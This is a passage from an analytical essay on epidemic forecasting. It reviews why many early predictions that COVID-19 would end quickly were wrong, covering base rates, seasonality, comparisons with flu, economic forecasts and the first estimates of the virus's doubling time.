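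Nadella and colleagues compared 35 predictions, made in 17 studies during the epidemic, with the actual deaths. Only 13 of the predictions (37%) fell between 50% and 150% of the actual number. The errors ranged from 89% too low in Guinea to 9,495% too high in Liberia, where one prediction exceeded the actual toll by more than 450,000 deaths.

Twenty-five of the 35 predictions were too high, but 11 of those 25 were among the 12 explicit worst cases, which should usually be too high. Another seven predictions were best cases, which assumed that every planned measure was in place. Four of these were still too high, which is better evidence of pessimism than the worst cases are. Of the other 16, which assumed neither extreme, ten were too high and six too low. A fair coin would come up heads at least ten times in 16 throws 23% of the time, so these 16 show little sign of bias in either direction.

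The method of comparison may also have inflated the results. Only three of the studies had predicted deaths. For the others, Nadella and colleagues multiplied the predicted cases by the study's own fatality rate or, if it had none, by 50%. Recorded deaths were about 40% of recorded cases, so if a study with no fatality rate had predicted the number of cases exactly, the deaths calculated from it would have been 25% too high.

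At the end of October 2014, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, reported continued growth in the region but some evidence of a slowdown in Liberia. Forecasts like this never became as famous as the forecast of a million cases. Researchers rarely go back to check outbreak forecasts, according to *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*. By 2020, most people mainly remembered a series of frightening numbers that hadn't come true.

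### "Most scares fizzle"

In January 2020, an amateur forecaster predicted that the new outbreak would probably level off before it went global. About a year later, the forecaster explained that swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all caused alarm and then fizzled out, so this outbreak had seemed likely to do the same.

This argument relies on a base rate, which is how often something happened in past cases judged similar. Good forecasters routinely start from one because it keeps them from giving too much weight to the vivid details of the latest case, but they run into trouble when they don't then adjust it for that case.

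The researcher David Manheim had written about influenza pandemics in his dissertation and, in 2018, published a paper criticising overconfident claims that pandemics would be rare. Even so, he didn't start saying that the United States should expect large numbers of deaths until early March 2020. Reviewing his mistakes that summer, he wrote that his initial assumptions had been too strong and that he had been slow to move from the base rate. He had also trusted the superforecasters' combined judgement over that of individuals, and the infectious disease experts he followed on Twitter were even slower than he was.

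Manheim wasn't sure how to avoid this next time. He thought that sticking to the base rate is right most of the time, and that following every new outbreak closely takes a great deal of effort. A reader replied that nobody can do better than the base rate unless somebody makes that effort. If forecasters all rely on each other, they can agree on a number that none of them has checked against the news.

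How low a number does the history support, though? Take six alarms from before COVID-19: SARS, H5N1, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. If none of them counts as a pandemic, the raw frequency is zero, but six outbreaks can't show that a pandemic is impossible. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, avoids this by adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event:

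probability = (events + 1) / (cases + 2)

H1N1 swine flu was a pandemic, so the record is one pandemic in six alarms, and the answer is 2/8, or 25%. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that the term refers to how far a disease spreads, not how deadly it is. The amateur forecaster had counted swine flu as a false alarm, which makes it no pandemics in six and gives 1/8, or 12.5%. That count is defensible for a forecast of deaths, but the forecaster was predicting that the new coronavirus wouldn't spread globally, and H1N1 had.

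Other choices give other answers.

| Past cases | Event | Events so far | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six alarms | Millions of deaths | 0 of 6 | 12.5% |
| The six alarms | Worldwide spread | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| The six alarms and swine flu in 1976 | Worldwide spread | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| SARS and MERS, both coronaviruses | Worldwide spread | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| SARS and H1N1, both able to spread widely between people | Worldwide spread | 1 of 2 | 50% |
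| An imagined list of 100 outbreaks, most of them minor | Worldwide spread | 1 of 100 | 2% |

A forecaster can get a low estimate by including enough minor outbreaks. The list of 100 is a poor guide because most minor outbreaks never infect thousands of people in a large city. The classes with only two cases aren't much better, because their estimates mostly reflect the rule itself, which gives 50% when there are no data. A more sceptical version of the rule, which adds only half an event and half a non-event, gives 7% for the six alarms if H1N1 doesn't count and 21% if it does.

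Another base rate is the chance of a pandemic in an ordinary year, but it applies only before an outbreak has begun. Flu pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about 4% of the years from 1918 to 2019. That would have been a sensible forecast for 2020 if nothing had happened yet, but by late January a new virus was already spreading from person to person.

All the estimates from the six alarms are too large to ignore. A one-in-eight chance of a million deaths is an expected toll of 125,000.

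They were also only starting points, and the news from Wuhan should have raised them. Suppose the evidence available by the end of January, including cases in several countries and the Chinese health minister's warning about spread before symptoms, was four times as likely if a pandemic was coming as if it wasn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four. Odds of 1 to 7 become 4 to 7, so 12.5% rises to 36%, and 25% rises to 57%. The factor of four is only an illustration. If the evidence was twice as likely, the probabilities rise to 22% and 40%.

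A forecaster would have needed evidence almost five times as likely if the outbreak was going to fizzle than if it wasn't to go from 12.5% down to 3%. There was little such evidence in January and some in February, when China's daily count was falling, but by February 20 the total was more than nine times the final count for SARS. The amateur forecaster later guessed that looking at the infection rates and at how control measures might fail would have suggested about 30%. A reader thought this was too high for the start of January and too low for the end, which seems about right.

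Past scores gave forecasters little reason to worry. A forecaster who gave a 3% probability of millions of deaths at each of the six alarms would have had an average Brier score of 0.0009 by the end of 2019. One who always said 12.5% would have averaged 0.016, so the first would have looked better. If both had given the same answers for COVID-19, their averages would have risen to 0.135 and 0.123. That one event would have reversed their ranking, but nobody could have seen this from the record beforehand.

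### Crying wolf

The same history helps explain why officials hesitate to raise the alarm. If one alarm in eight is real, an official who treats every alarm as real will be wrong seven times out of eight, and people may stop listening. In early 2020, Manheim thought there was reason to be very concerned about the new virus, but he also warned that officials could damage their credibility with repeated false alarms.

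In 1976, CDC staff expected criticism whatever happened. One of them told Neustadt and Fineberg that it was "a no-win situation". If a pandemic came, people would be angry that they couldn't get vaccinated when they wanted, and if none came, they would accuse the agency of crying wolf and wasting public money.

President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the programme reached 45 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came. Doctors found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and sometimes fatal condition, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer as director of the CDC in February.

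WHO also faced criticism after 2009. By June 2010, the charge that H1N1 had been a "fake pandemic" had become mainstream, according to *Archive of Swine Flu Pandemic Communication Updates* (2009). H1N1 was a pandemic by the usual definition, but many people had understood the word to mean something much deadlier.

The effect of these episodes on public trust is less clear. Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered the 1976 programme as a fiasco or worse. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and might even have been positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time. But they admitted that nobody had good information on this.

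Officials can warn people without claiming to know what will happen. If they announce a one-in-ten chance and nothing happens, they haven't been proved wrong, whereas Mathews predicted a million deaths and was wrong when they didn't occur. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola in 2014 and about the coronavirus in February 2020. Slate Star Codex didn't count the first warning as a failed prediction, because Tufekci had argued only that the outbreak might become very bad and that people should prepare.

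Officials can also prepare in stages. Russell Alexander, a member of the 1976 committee, suggested making the vaccine but waiting for more evidence before injecting it. He wanted to know what evidence would justify each step. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, arguing that air travellers could spread the flu across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people, and that the vaccine took two weeks to work. This objection was serious, but vaccinations began only in October, by which time nobody had found the virus outside Fort Dix for eight months. Neustadt and Fineberg regard the committee's failure to discuss Alexander's question as a lost opportunity.

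Sencer and Millar still defend the decision, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They put the programme's direct cost at $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 money. Sencer was defending his own record, but his argument holds on financial grounds. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, spending $500 million is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $5 billion of damage in a pandemic. This calculation leaves out the people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. Most of the risk to them came from injecting the vaccine before anyone knew whether the virus was still spreading.

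## Who expected COVID-19 to be over within months, and why

Most people who predicted a short outbreak in early 2020 gave no probability, and many gave no exact date, so we can't score their predictions as strictly as those of the superforecasters. Their reasons are easier to check. Some expected governments to contain the virus as they had contained SARS. Some expected warm weather to stop it, and others thought it would do less harm than ordinary flu. Several combined these arguments.

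### Containment

Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist who became famous during the SARS epidemic, was the Chinese government's senior medical adviser. On 28 January he predicted that the epidemic would peak in seven or ten days. On 2 February he changed this to another 10 to 14 days, according to China Daily's *Zhong Nanshan amends prediction for coronavirus peak* (2020). He said that SARS had lasted nearly six months and that China had since become better at controlling epidemics. On 11 February he expected the peak in mid or late February and hoped that the outbreak would be over "in something like April", the Bangkok Post reported.

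Zhong's predictions of the peak are hard to judge. On 2 February he predicted that it would come between 12 and 16 February. The daily count did jump in that period, but mainly because the criteria for recording cases had changed.

His prediction of the end was good. On 11 March Wuhan reported only eight new cases, and the other cities of Hubei province had reported none for a week. Zhong had based his forecast partly on the government's measures, and new cases were already falling in Guangdong, where he worked. He deserves credit, since many people outside China doubted such measures could work.

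But China had only suppressed its first wave. It had about 80,000 reported cases, and even if the true number was 20 times as high, only about 0.1% of its 1.4 billion people had caught the virus. Almost everybody else could still catch it from a traveller, and China had found 85 imported cases by 11 March. The government kept strict controls for most of the next three years, and when it dropped them, a huge Omicron outbreak followed.

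On 12 March Zhong also said that the rest of the world could bring the pandemic under control by June if most countries acted like China, according to Xinhua's *Global COVID-19 controllable "by June" if most countries act like China* (2020). He warned that it would take longer if countries didn't take the threat seriously. Most countries didn't act like China, so the later course of the pandemic doesn't refute his projection.

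But the condition was already doubtful. China must have cut transmission by at least 50 to 60% to reverse its epidemic, according to *Projecting the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 through the postpandemic period* (Kissler, Tedijanto and colleagues, 2020). Shenzhen cut transmission by about 85%, but early data from Seattle suggested a cut of only 30 to 45%, which left each case infecting about 1.4 others. With a generation time of five days, cases would still double about every ten days.

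In April, Zhong said that the pandemic could be under control by the end of the month, though it might return the following spring, according to Ho's *Covid-19 could be under control by end of April*. This prediction was much less accurate than the one Zhong had made for China in February.

In the United States, President Trump also expected containment to work. On 26 February he said that the country's 15 cases would be "close to zero" within a couple of days, according to the White House transcript (2020). He was counting known patients and subtracting those who recovered. That count could show where the epidemic was heading only if nobody else was infected, and a reporter at the briefing said that the country had tested fewer than 500 people. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's principal deputy director, said at the same briefing to expect more cases and that the course of the next weeks and months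 was very uncertain.

### Warm weather

Trump had given a different reason for optimism on 10 February. "A lot of people think that goes away in April with the heat," he told a meeting of state governors, according to the White House. He also said that day that China's president, Xi Jinping, had told him much the same, according to Chinascope. Some doctors agreed. Paul Offit, a vaccine expert at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted that the virus would fade in the summer as most respiratory viruses do, according to KFF Health News. Zhong said in March that viruses of this family were usually less active in warm months, according to *Coronavirus pandemic 'could be over by June' if countries act* (Yao and Zhang, 2020).

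There was some basis for expecting COVID-19 to fade in warm weather, because two coronaviruses that cause common colds, OC43 and HKU1, return every winter and fade in spring. Kissler and colleagues used five seasons of American data on these two viruses to estimate how much of the pattern was due to the time of year. In their best-fitting model, R0 varied from 2.2 in winter to 1.7 in summer. The colds fade in spring largely because many people have just had them, but a virus with an R0 of 1.7 still spreads easily if nobody is immune.

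Suppose 45% of the population is immune to one of these viruses. In winter each case then infects 2.2 × 0.55 = 1.2 others, and cases rise. In summer each case infects 1.7 × 0.55 = 0.94 others, and cases fall. A fairly small seasonal change is enough to end the outbreak because immunity has already brought the number of infections per case close to 1. Hardly anyone was immune to the new virus, so each case would infect 1.7 others even in summer.

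A stronger seasonal effect couldn't have ended the pandemic either. Kissler and colleagues also considered a 40% summer drop, similar to that of flu in New York, which would lower an R0 of 2.2 to 1.3. At a generation time of five days, cases would still double about every 13 days, instead of every four or five. People would then need to cut their contacts by only about a quarter to make cases fall, so warm weather could have contributed to a quiet summer in some places.

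People could have seen much of this in February, without the model that Kissler and colleagues published in April. SARS had ended in July 2003, but health workers had isolated the patients, so its end was weak evidence that heat had stopped the virus. The H1N1 flu of 2009, which was also new to most people, had infected at least a million Americans by late June, according to a CDC estimate at the time. And the new coronavirus was already spreading in Singapore, where it is hot all year.

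### The comparison with flu

On 24 January 2020 William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, called the risk from the coronavirus trivial. He said in KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* that it would be "a blip on the horizon" compared with flu, which can kill up to 61,000 Americans a year.

In the title of a podcast released on 18 February, the journal JAMA called the flu epidemic "More Serious Than Coronavirus in the US". The guest was Timothy Uyeki, who led the CDC's coronavirus response team. According to the description of JAMA's *The 2020 Influenza Epidemic* (2020), flu had already caused an estimated 250,000 hospital admissions and 14,000 deaths that season, while COVID-19 affected few people in the country.

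In mid-February 2020, an American was far more likely to die of flu than of COVID-19, and doctors had good reason to remind people of it. But the comparison is misleading as a forecast, because it compares a flu season that has been running for months with an epidemic that has barely started.

On 2 March, in PBS's *Dr. Paul Offit* (2020), Offit used the comparison with flu as a forecast, saying he couldn't imagine that the virus would do even a tenth of the damage that flu does in the United States every year. Flu had killed between 18,000 and 46,000 people that season, he noted, and the coronavirus had killed two. But if deaths double every four days, two become 18,000 in under eight weeks. By the end of April the United States had recorded more than 50,000 deaths from the coronavirus.

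Offit's mistake is odd because he got so much right in the same interview. He thought WHO was too optimistic about containment. He expected the virus to spread much like flu, partly through people with mild symptoms, and to be somewhat deadlier. Such a virus should kill at least as many people as flu does unless something else stops it. A summer decline might have stopped it, but only if it had come soon and been very strong.

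The comparison also leaves out the partial immunity that many people have to flu from earlier infections or vaccines. Even if the coronavirus had killed only 0.1% of the people it infected, a usual figure for flu, an epidemic that infected 60% of Americans would have killed about 200,000, more than three times Schaffner's figure for a bad flu year.

A better comparison was with a flu pandemic, in which a new strain meets a population with little immunity. JAMA (2020) had suggested this in its description of a 7 February interview with Fauci, eleven days before the podcast with Uyeki. The description said the outbreak seemed to be "acting more like bad pandemic influenza" than like SARS, because it spread more efficiently than SARS and killed a smaller share of patients. This comparison implied that the epidemic would be hard to contain and could return in later waves.

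Offit later joked about his PBS appearance. "If you're going to be wrong, be wrong in front of millions of people," he told KFF Health News.

### What the economists assumed

Economists had to make assumptions about the epidemic to forecast growth in 2020. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, both assumed a short outbreak in their main forecasts.

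In January 2020 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% that year. On 22 February its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told the G20 finance ministers that under the fund's baseline scenario, China's economy would return to normal in the second quarter. China would then grow by 5.6%, 0.4 percentage points less than expected. World growth would be about 0.1 percentage points lower, an effect the IMF (2020) called "relatively minor and short-lived". Georgieva also said that there was too much uncertainty to forecast reliably and that the fund was looking at "more dire scenarios".

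The OECD's *Coronavirus* (2020), published on 2 March, was gloomier. Its baseline assumed that the epidemic would peak in China in the first quarter and that outbreaks elsewhere would be mild and contained. In that case, world growth would fall to 2.4% and recover in 2021. In a second scenario, called "domino", the virus would spread widely in Asia, Europe and North America, and growth would fall to 1.5%.

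| Date in 2020 | Assumption about the epidemic | World growth in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| January, IMF | No epidemic | 3.3% |
| 22 February, IMF baseline | China back to normal in the second quarter | About 3.2% |
| 2 March, OECD baseline | Peak in China by the end of March, little spread elsewhere | 2.4% |
| 2 March, OECD "domino" | Wide spread in the northern hemisphere | 1.5% |
| 4 March, IMF | Containment in China no longer the baseline | Below 2.9% |
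| Outcome | Pandemic | About −3% |

Both baselines depended on the outbreak going roughly as SARS had, with a peak after a few months and little spread afterwards, but the institutions didn't simply copy the economic effects of SARS. The OECD pointed out that China had become far more important to the world economy since 2003, so the same shock would now do more damage abroad.

On 22 February the IMF could cite WHO, which thought that countries could still contain the virus. The OECD had less excuse, because it used information up to 28 February, when Italy and South Korea already had serious outbreaks, and it noted that a fast-rising share of cases was outside China. Boone (2020), then the OECD's chief economist, described containment to China with limited outbreaks elsewhere as a "best-case scenario", which made it a poor choice for a central forecast. If the OECD had given its two scenarios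 equal weight, it would have forecast growth of just under 2%.

The epidemic assumption explains only part of the error. The "domino" scenario was right about the spread, but an economist who had picked it would still have made a forecast about 4.5 points too high. In that scenario, demand in the affected economies fell by 2% for two quarters, a fairly mild recession compared with the financial crisis of 2008–09, when demand in the OECD countries fell by 3.75%. The OECD thought that other countries might not fully copy China's restrictions, and it didn't foresee how much they would close down.

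The IMF abandoned its baseline after eleven days. On 4 March it said that it could no longer assume the virus would be contained largely within China, and that the world economy would grow more slowly than in 2019 (*Joint Press Conference on Covid-19*, 2020). In April it forecast that the economy would shrink by 3%, which was about right. In June it lowered the forecast to almost −5%, which was too pessimistic.

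### Those who expected it to last

Some people expected a long epidemic from the start. On 7 January Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Georgetown University, wrote that the pneumonia in Wuhan might be "Disease X", WHO's name for an unknown germ that could cause a devastating epidemic. When China announced on 20 January that 14 health workers had caught the virus, he was sure it would spread much further. He told KFF Health News that he later emailed a warning to journalists and a dozen doctors and officials, and "just got silence". On 2 February the New York Times reported that many leading experts thought a pandemic was likely.

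At the White House briefing where Trump predicted cases would soon be close to zero, Fauci said it was "quite conceivable" that the virus would outlast the season and return the following year. He also said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Two weeks later, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told Bergen (2020) that deaths would far exceed those of any severe flu season. *The COVID-19 epidemic, its mortality, and the role of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a paper from that spring, cites research by Anderson and colleagues, who expected the epidemic to start slowly and last longer than a flu epidemic.

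Kissler and colleagues published the most detailed early work on duration on 14 April. They projected that people might have to keep their distance, at least some of the time, into 2022. They simulated a policy in which a government imposes restrictions when 35 people in 10,000 are infected and lifts them when the number falls to five. The policy aimed to keep the number of critically ill patients within the capacity of American hospitals. Restrictions had to be in force 25% to 75% of the time, depending on R0 and the season.

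A rough calculation shows why this takes years. The United States had 0.89 free critical care beds for every 10,000 adults. Kissler and colleagues assumed that 1.32% of infected people would need one, for ten days on average. Hospitals could therefore cope with

0.89 / (10 × 0.0132) ≈ 6.7

new infections a day per 10,000 people. With an R0 of 2.2, an epidemic stops growing without restrictions once about 55% of people are immune, or 5,500 in 10,000. At 6.7 infections a day, that takes about 810 days, from March 2020 to late May 2022. If hospitals had twice as many beds, it would take until April 2021. The full model gave similar dates, with restrictions ending in early to mid-2021 if hospitals doubled their capacity.

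A country could shorten its epidemic by suppressing the virus and keeping it out, as China did for a while, or by letting it spread quickly and overwhelm its hospitals. Otherwise it had to wait for a vaccine or a good treatment, which Kissler and colleagues said could shorten the restrictions. Their projection that restrictions might last into 2022 assumed neither would arrive, so nobody can check it directly, because the first vaccines came in December 2020.

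They also projected what might happen afterwards, up to 2025. If immunity lasted about 40 weeks, the virus would probably return every year. If it lasted two years, outbreaks would tend to come every other year, and if it was permanent, the virus could disappear for five years or more. In their best-known scenario, immunity lasted two years and people had some protection gained from common cold viruses, so COVID-19 seemed to vanish for up to three years before resurging in 2024. In reality, COVID-19 never seemed to vanish, but the broader conclusion, that the virus would probably keep circulating if immunity was temporary, was right.

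### Why it lasted

In the simplest epidemic models, people who recover stay immune for good. A new virus then causes one intense wave and dies out as it runs out of people to infect, as *The Interaction of Natural and Vaccine-Induced Immunity with Social Distancing* explains. In spring 2020 most countries stopped the first wave long before that point, which saved lives but left most of the population susceptible.

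*Investigation of turning points in the effectiveness of Covid-19 social distancing* modelled the effects of distancing in Austria and Slovenia. Distancing sharply reduced infections and deaths at first. In autumn and winter the virus spread more easily while many people still had no immunity, and the large outbreaks that followed cancelled much of the earlier gain. In the model, deaths with distancing gradually approached the number without it. The delay could still be valuable if a vaccine or a better treatment arrived before the next wave.

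In every simulation by Kissler and colleagues of a single period of distancing, infections rose again after it ended. In one case, distancing cut transmission by 60% for 20 weeks, but the later peak was almost as high as it would have been without distancing, because hardly anyone had become immune in the meantime. If the restrictions ended just before winter, the peak could be even higher. Similarly, in the 1918 flu pandemic, American cities that had kept their autumn peak low tended to have a larger one in winter, after they had lifted their measures.

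A careful forecaster could have foreseen both problems in February 2020. Reported cases were a tiny fraction of any large country's population, and China's success depended on restrictions that it would want to lift. Even without knowing how the virus would evolve, the forecaster could have seen that a falling case count didn't mean the epidemic was over.

Waning immunity was harder to foresee. Immunity to two common cold coronaviruses seemed to last about 45 weeks, but infection with SARS could give longer protection. In February either seemed possible for the new virus. A forecaster could have given reinfection a substantial probability but couldn't have known how soon it would matter. Waning immunity made little difference to whether the pandemic would end by summer, since so few people had been infected even once.

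New variants made the pandemic last longer still. *Projecting the SARS-CoV-2 transition from pandemicity to endemicity* notes that the virus came back even in China, Australia and New Zealand, partly because travellers brought it in and partly because variants such as Omicron could escape immunity. In February 2020 virologists knew that viruses mutate, but nobody could have predicted Omicron or when it would appear. Variants were still hard to predict two years later. *Modelling the medium-term dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in England* used more than two years of data to project infections to the end of 2022, and it projected a decline only "if no new variants emerge".

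Fauci estimated that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half, but Britain and the United States both approved one within ten months. Even that was much longer than Trump, Offit and the OECD expected the outbreak to last.

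## How the first estimates of its speed came out too low

Any forecast for the spring of 2020 depended on how fast the virus was spreading. In late January, the first two estimates in leading medical journals put the doubling time in Wuhan at about a week. The actual doubling time was probably closer to three or four days. The researchers had to work quickly with very few cases, and the Chinese case counts already had large gaps when researchers first saw them.

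### Forty-one cases

On 31 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, and by 5 January it had reported 59. On 11 January the official count fell to 41, for which the commission gave no reason, and it was still 41 on 16 January. Qingyuan Zhao, a Cambridge statistician from Wuhan, worked on one of the early estimates. In *Small Data, Big Time*, Zhao guesses that only 41 patients had tested positive for the new coronavirus.

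The commission also said on 11 January that there had been no new cases since 3 January and that no doctors or nurses had caught the disease. This was wrong. On 29 January, Li, Guan and colleagues (2020), many of them from China's disease control centre, described the city's first 425 confirmed cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. Of these patients, 248, including seven health workers, had fallen ill between 1 and 11 January.

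Testing was one problem. Investigators had to send samples to Beijing, and confirming a case took at least three to five days. According to Zhao, local disease control staff had no approved test kits until 16 January, but Li and colleagues write that Wuhan received testing materials on 11 January. Even if they are right, few new patients could have had a confirmed result while the count was unchanged.

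The case definition was another problem. A booklet with a green cover listed four signs for doctors to look for: fever, pneumonia on a scan, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after three days of antibiotics. Three signs were enough if the patient had been to the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first patients had worked or shopped. The city's health commission then printed one with a white cover, which required all four signs and a link to the market. It is still unclear who added this rule, and Li and colleagues describe only a looser definition, close to the green booklet's. But Zhao cites reports that some hospitals left out patients because they had no link to the market.

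Among patients who fell ill between 1 and 11 January and whose exposure history Li and colleagues knew, only 19 of 196 had been to the market. Doctors who followed the white booklet's rule would therefore have missed about nine in ten of these patients and found no evidence that the virus was spreading elsewhere in the city.

Meanwhile the hospitals were filling up. By 10 January patients occupied all 16 intensive care beds that Zhongnan Hospital had set aside for pneumonia. Jinyintan Hospital had at least five wards with more than 40 suspected cases each, or over 200 in total.

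After the standstill, the count rose from 62 on 19 January to 198 the next day, and from 698 on 27 January to 1,590 the day after. Much of this rise was a backlog, so neither the standstill nor the jumps show how fast the virus was spreading.

### Estimating the outbreak from abroad

By 16 January, Thailand and Japan had found three infected travellers from Wuhan. A team at Imperial College London realised that these three cases could reveal more about the outbreak than the city's own count. Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, used a simple formula:

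total cases = cases found abroad / chance that any one case is found abroad

About 19 million people lived in the area that Wuhan's airport served, and 3,301 passengers flew abroad each day, so a given person had about a 1 in 5,800 chance of flying abroad on a given day. The team assumed ten days between infection and detection, which raises the chance to about 1 in 580. Three cases abroad then imply roughly 1,700 in Wuhan. The published estimate was 1,723 people with symptoms by 12 January, with a 95% confidence interval from 427 to 4,471.

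The interval is wide because it rests on three people, and the assumptions add uncertainty. If the airport served only the city's 11 million residents, the estimate falls to 996. If detection took eight days, it rises to 2,155. But even the lowest limit that Imai and colleagues calculated, 190 cases, was more than four times the 44 that countries had reported. The estimate also left out people with mild or no symptoms.

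The official count on 11 January missed most of the people who were already ill. By 22 January, laboratories had confirmed 295 patients who had fallen ill by 11 January, seven times the official count on that day. Many others had presumably never been tested.

The team's second report under the same title (2020) estimated 4,000 cases by 18 January, with a range from 1,000 to 9,700. It warned against concluding that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because there were still very few exported cases and reports arrived late. The method could roughly estimate the outbreak's size, but not yet how fast it was growing.

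### Two papers and their data

Li and colleagues estimated that cases doubled every 7.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 14 days. They based this on cases with no link to the market in people who fell ill between 10 December and 4 January. They stopped at 4 January because doctors would probably find a larger share of cases after the outbreak became public, which would make growth look faster than it was.

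Zhao fitted a much simpler model to the same patients. When an epidemic grows exponentially, the logarithm of the daily number of new cases rises in a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Zhao's method, a Poisson log-linear regression, finds the best line while allowing for random variation in small daily counts. The slope was 0.187 per day, so cases doubled every 3.7 days, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.1. This line fitted the data well, but a curve that doubles every 7.4 days clearly didn't. Li and colleagues gave few details of their model, so it is hard to say why its estimate was so different.

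A rough check also suggests that a doubling time of 7.4 days was too long. Of the 425 patients, 47 fell ill before 1 January. If that number had doubled every 7.4 days, it would have reached about 700 by 29 January, the day the paper appeared. By then Wuhan had confirmed 1,905 cases, and several times as many people with the same symptoms were waiting for a test. Better testing explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

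However, Zhao's 3.7 days may be a little too fast, because missing early cases makes growth look faster than it was. Testing began in January, and by then people who fell ill in mid-December were more likely to have recovered or died without a test than those who fell ill at New Year.

The other paper, Wu, Leung and Leung's *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread* (2020), appeared in the Lancet on 31 January. It used the 78 cases found outside mainland China by 28 January rather than Wuhan's own counts, and estimated a doubling time of 6.4 days, with an interval from 5.8 to 7.1.

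That interval is far too narrow. Wu and colleagues used only patients who had fallen ill by 19 January, since many later ones would still have been waiting for a diagnosis. According to Zhao, there were just 17 such cases. A log-linear fit to them gives a doubling time of 5.9 days, close to the published figure, but with an interval from 3.4 to 15.7 days. Including patients who fell ill up to 23 January lowers the estimate to 3.9 days. Wu and colleagues reported such a narrow interval because they treated the SARS serial interval and the number of infections from animals as known in their main model.

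*Real-time nowcast and forecast on the extent of the Wuhan CoV outbreak* (Leung and Wu, 2020) put R0 between 1.92 and 2.31 on 27 January. Four days later the team raised the range to 2.47 to 2.86, which doesn't overlap with the first. Their estimate of infections in Wuhan by 25 January rose from about 44,000 to 76,000.

Still, the Lancet paper warned that self-sustaining outbreaks in major cities around the world could become inevitable without large-scale public health measures.

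### What the travel ban hid

On 23 January the authorities closed Wuhan, and almost nobody could leave. Someone infected on 15 January had eight days to travel abroad before the closure, while someone infected on 22 January had only one. Exported cases therefore included few recent infections, which made the epidemic seem to spread more slowly than it did.

Zhao corrected for this by assuming that the chance of leaving was proportional to the time left before the ban:

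exported cases infected on day t ∝ e^(rt) × (L − t)

Suppose that infections double every 2.7 days and that a travel ban stops anyone leaving Wuhan from 24 January. About six times as many people catch the virus on 20 January as on 13 January, but those infected on 20 January have four days to travel before the ban, while those infected on 13 January have eleven. The later group therefore produces only about 2.2 times as many exported cases. An analyst who ignored the ban would think that infections were doubling about every six days.

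To use the formula, Zhao needed to know when each traveller had caught the virus. Detailed case histories published by Hong Kong and other places helped to estimate this. One woman from Wuhan, for example, had left the city by train on 22 January and developed a fever the next day. A computer can draw a random incubation period, with a mean of 5.2 days, and count back from the first symptoms to get a possible infection date. It rejects any date on which the traveller wasn't in Wuhan. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of likely dates.

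Fitting ordinary exponential growth to 46 exported cases gave a doubling time of 4.6 days. Correcting for the ban lowered the estimate to 2.7 days, and most of the simulated sets of infection dates gave between 2.0 and 3.6 days.

The correction may be slightly too strong because it assumes that the number of travellers was steady. If more people left Wuhan as the New Year holiday approached, late infections were more likely to reach other countries than the formula allows, and the true doubling time was somewhat longer than the corrected estimate.

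### Faster estimates at the time

Zhao and two co-authors had posted an earlier version of this analysis online on 9 February 2020, in which they estimated a doubling time of 2.9 days. They tried several journals, but none published it.

Two days later a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory posted a similar result from different data. In *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) looked at travel within China, which was much heavier than travel abroad. Before the ban, about 40,000 to 140,000 people left Wuhan for other provinces every day. Those provinces had test kits and were looking hard for their first cases. The team estimated a doubling time of 2.4 days from the dates on which the first infected travellers reached 26 provinces. A second model, based on daily case counts outside Hubei province, gave 2.3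 days.

Sanche and colleagues also tested how their estimate would change if the other provinces had become better at finding cases during January. In the worst case they considered, the doubling time rose to 3.3 days. Deaths in Hubei in late January, which depended less on testing, doubled about every 2.6 to 3.2 days.

The fastest figures came from the official counts and were the least reliable. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* (Read, Bridgen and colleagues, 2021), first posted in January 2020, reported doubling times of about two days, based on confirmed cases between 14 and 25 January. The first of these counts, 41, had not changed for days. Read and colleagues warned that bunched reports could make growth look too fast. The same problem affects *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*, which found a doubling time of 2.5 days for reported cases in Hubei.

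*Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID‐19) in China* estimated slower growth, with cases doubling every 5.3 days, based on 145 people who had been in Wuhan and fell ill outside Hubei. It corrected for late reports but not for the travel ban, so growth may have been faster than this.

### From doubling time to R0

Most early studies emphasised R0, which is harder to estimate than the growth rate. Zhao uses a formula that connects the two:

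R0 = 1 / M(−r)

People who catch the virus today catch it from people infected days earlier, when the epidemic was smaller. Suppose cases double every four days, and half of all transmission happens four days after a person's own infection and half after eight. New infections four days ago were half of today's number, and eight days ago they were a quarter, for an average of three eighths. That average is M(−r), and R0 is its reciprocal, so each earlier case must have infected an average of 8/3, or about 2.7, people. If every generation takes the same time T, the formula becomes R0 = e^(rT).

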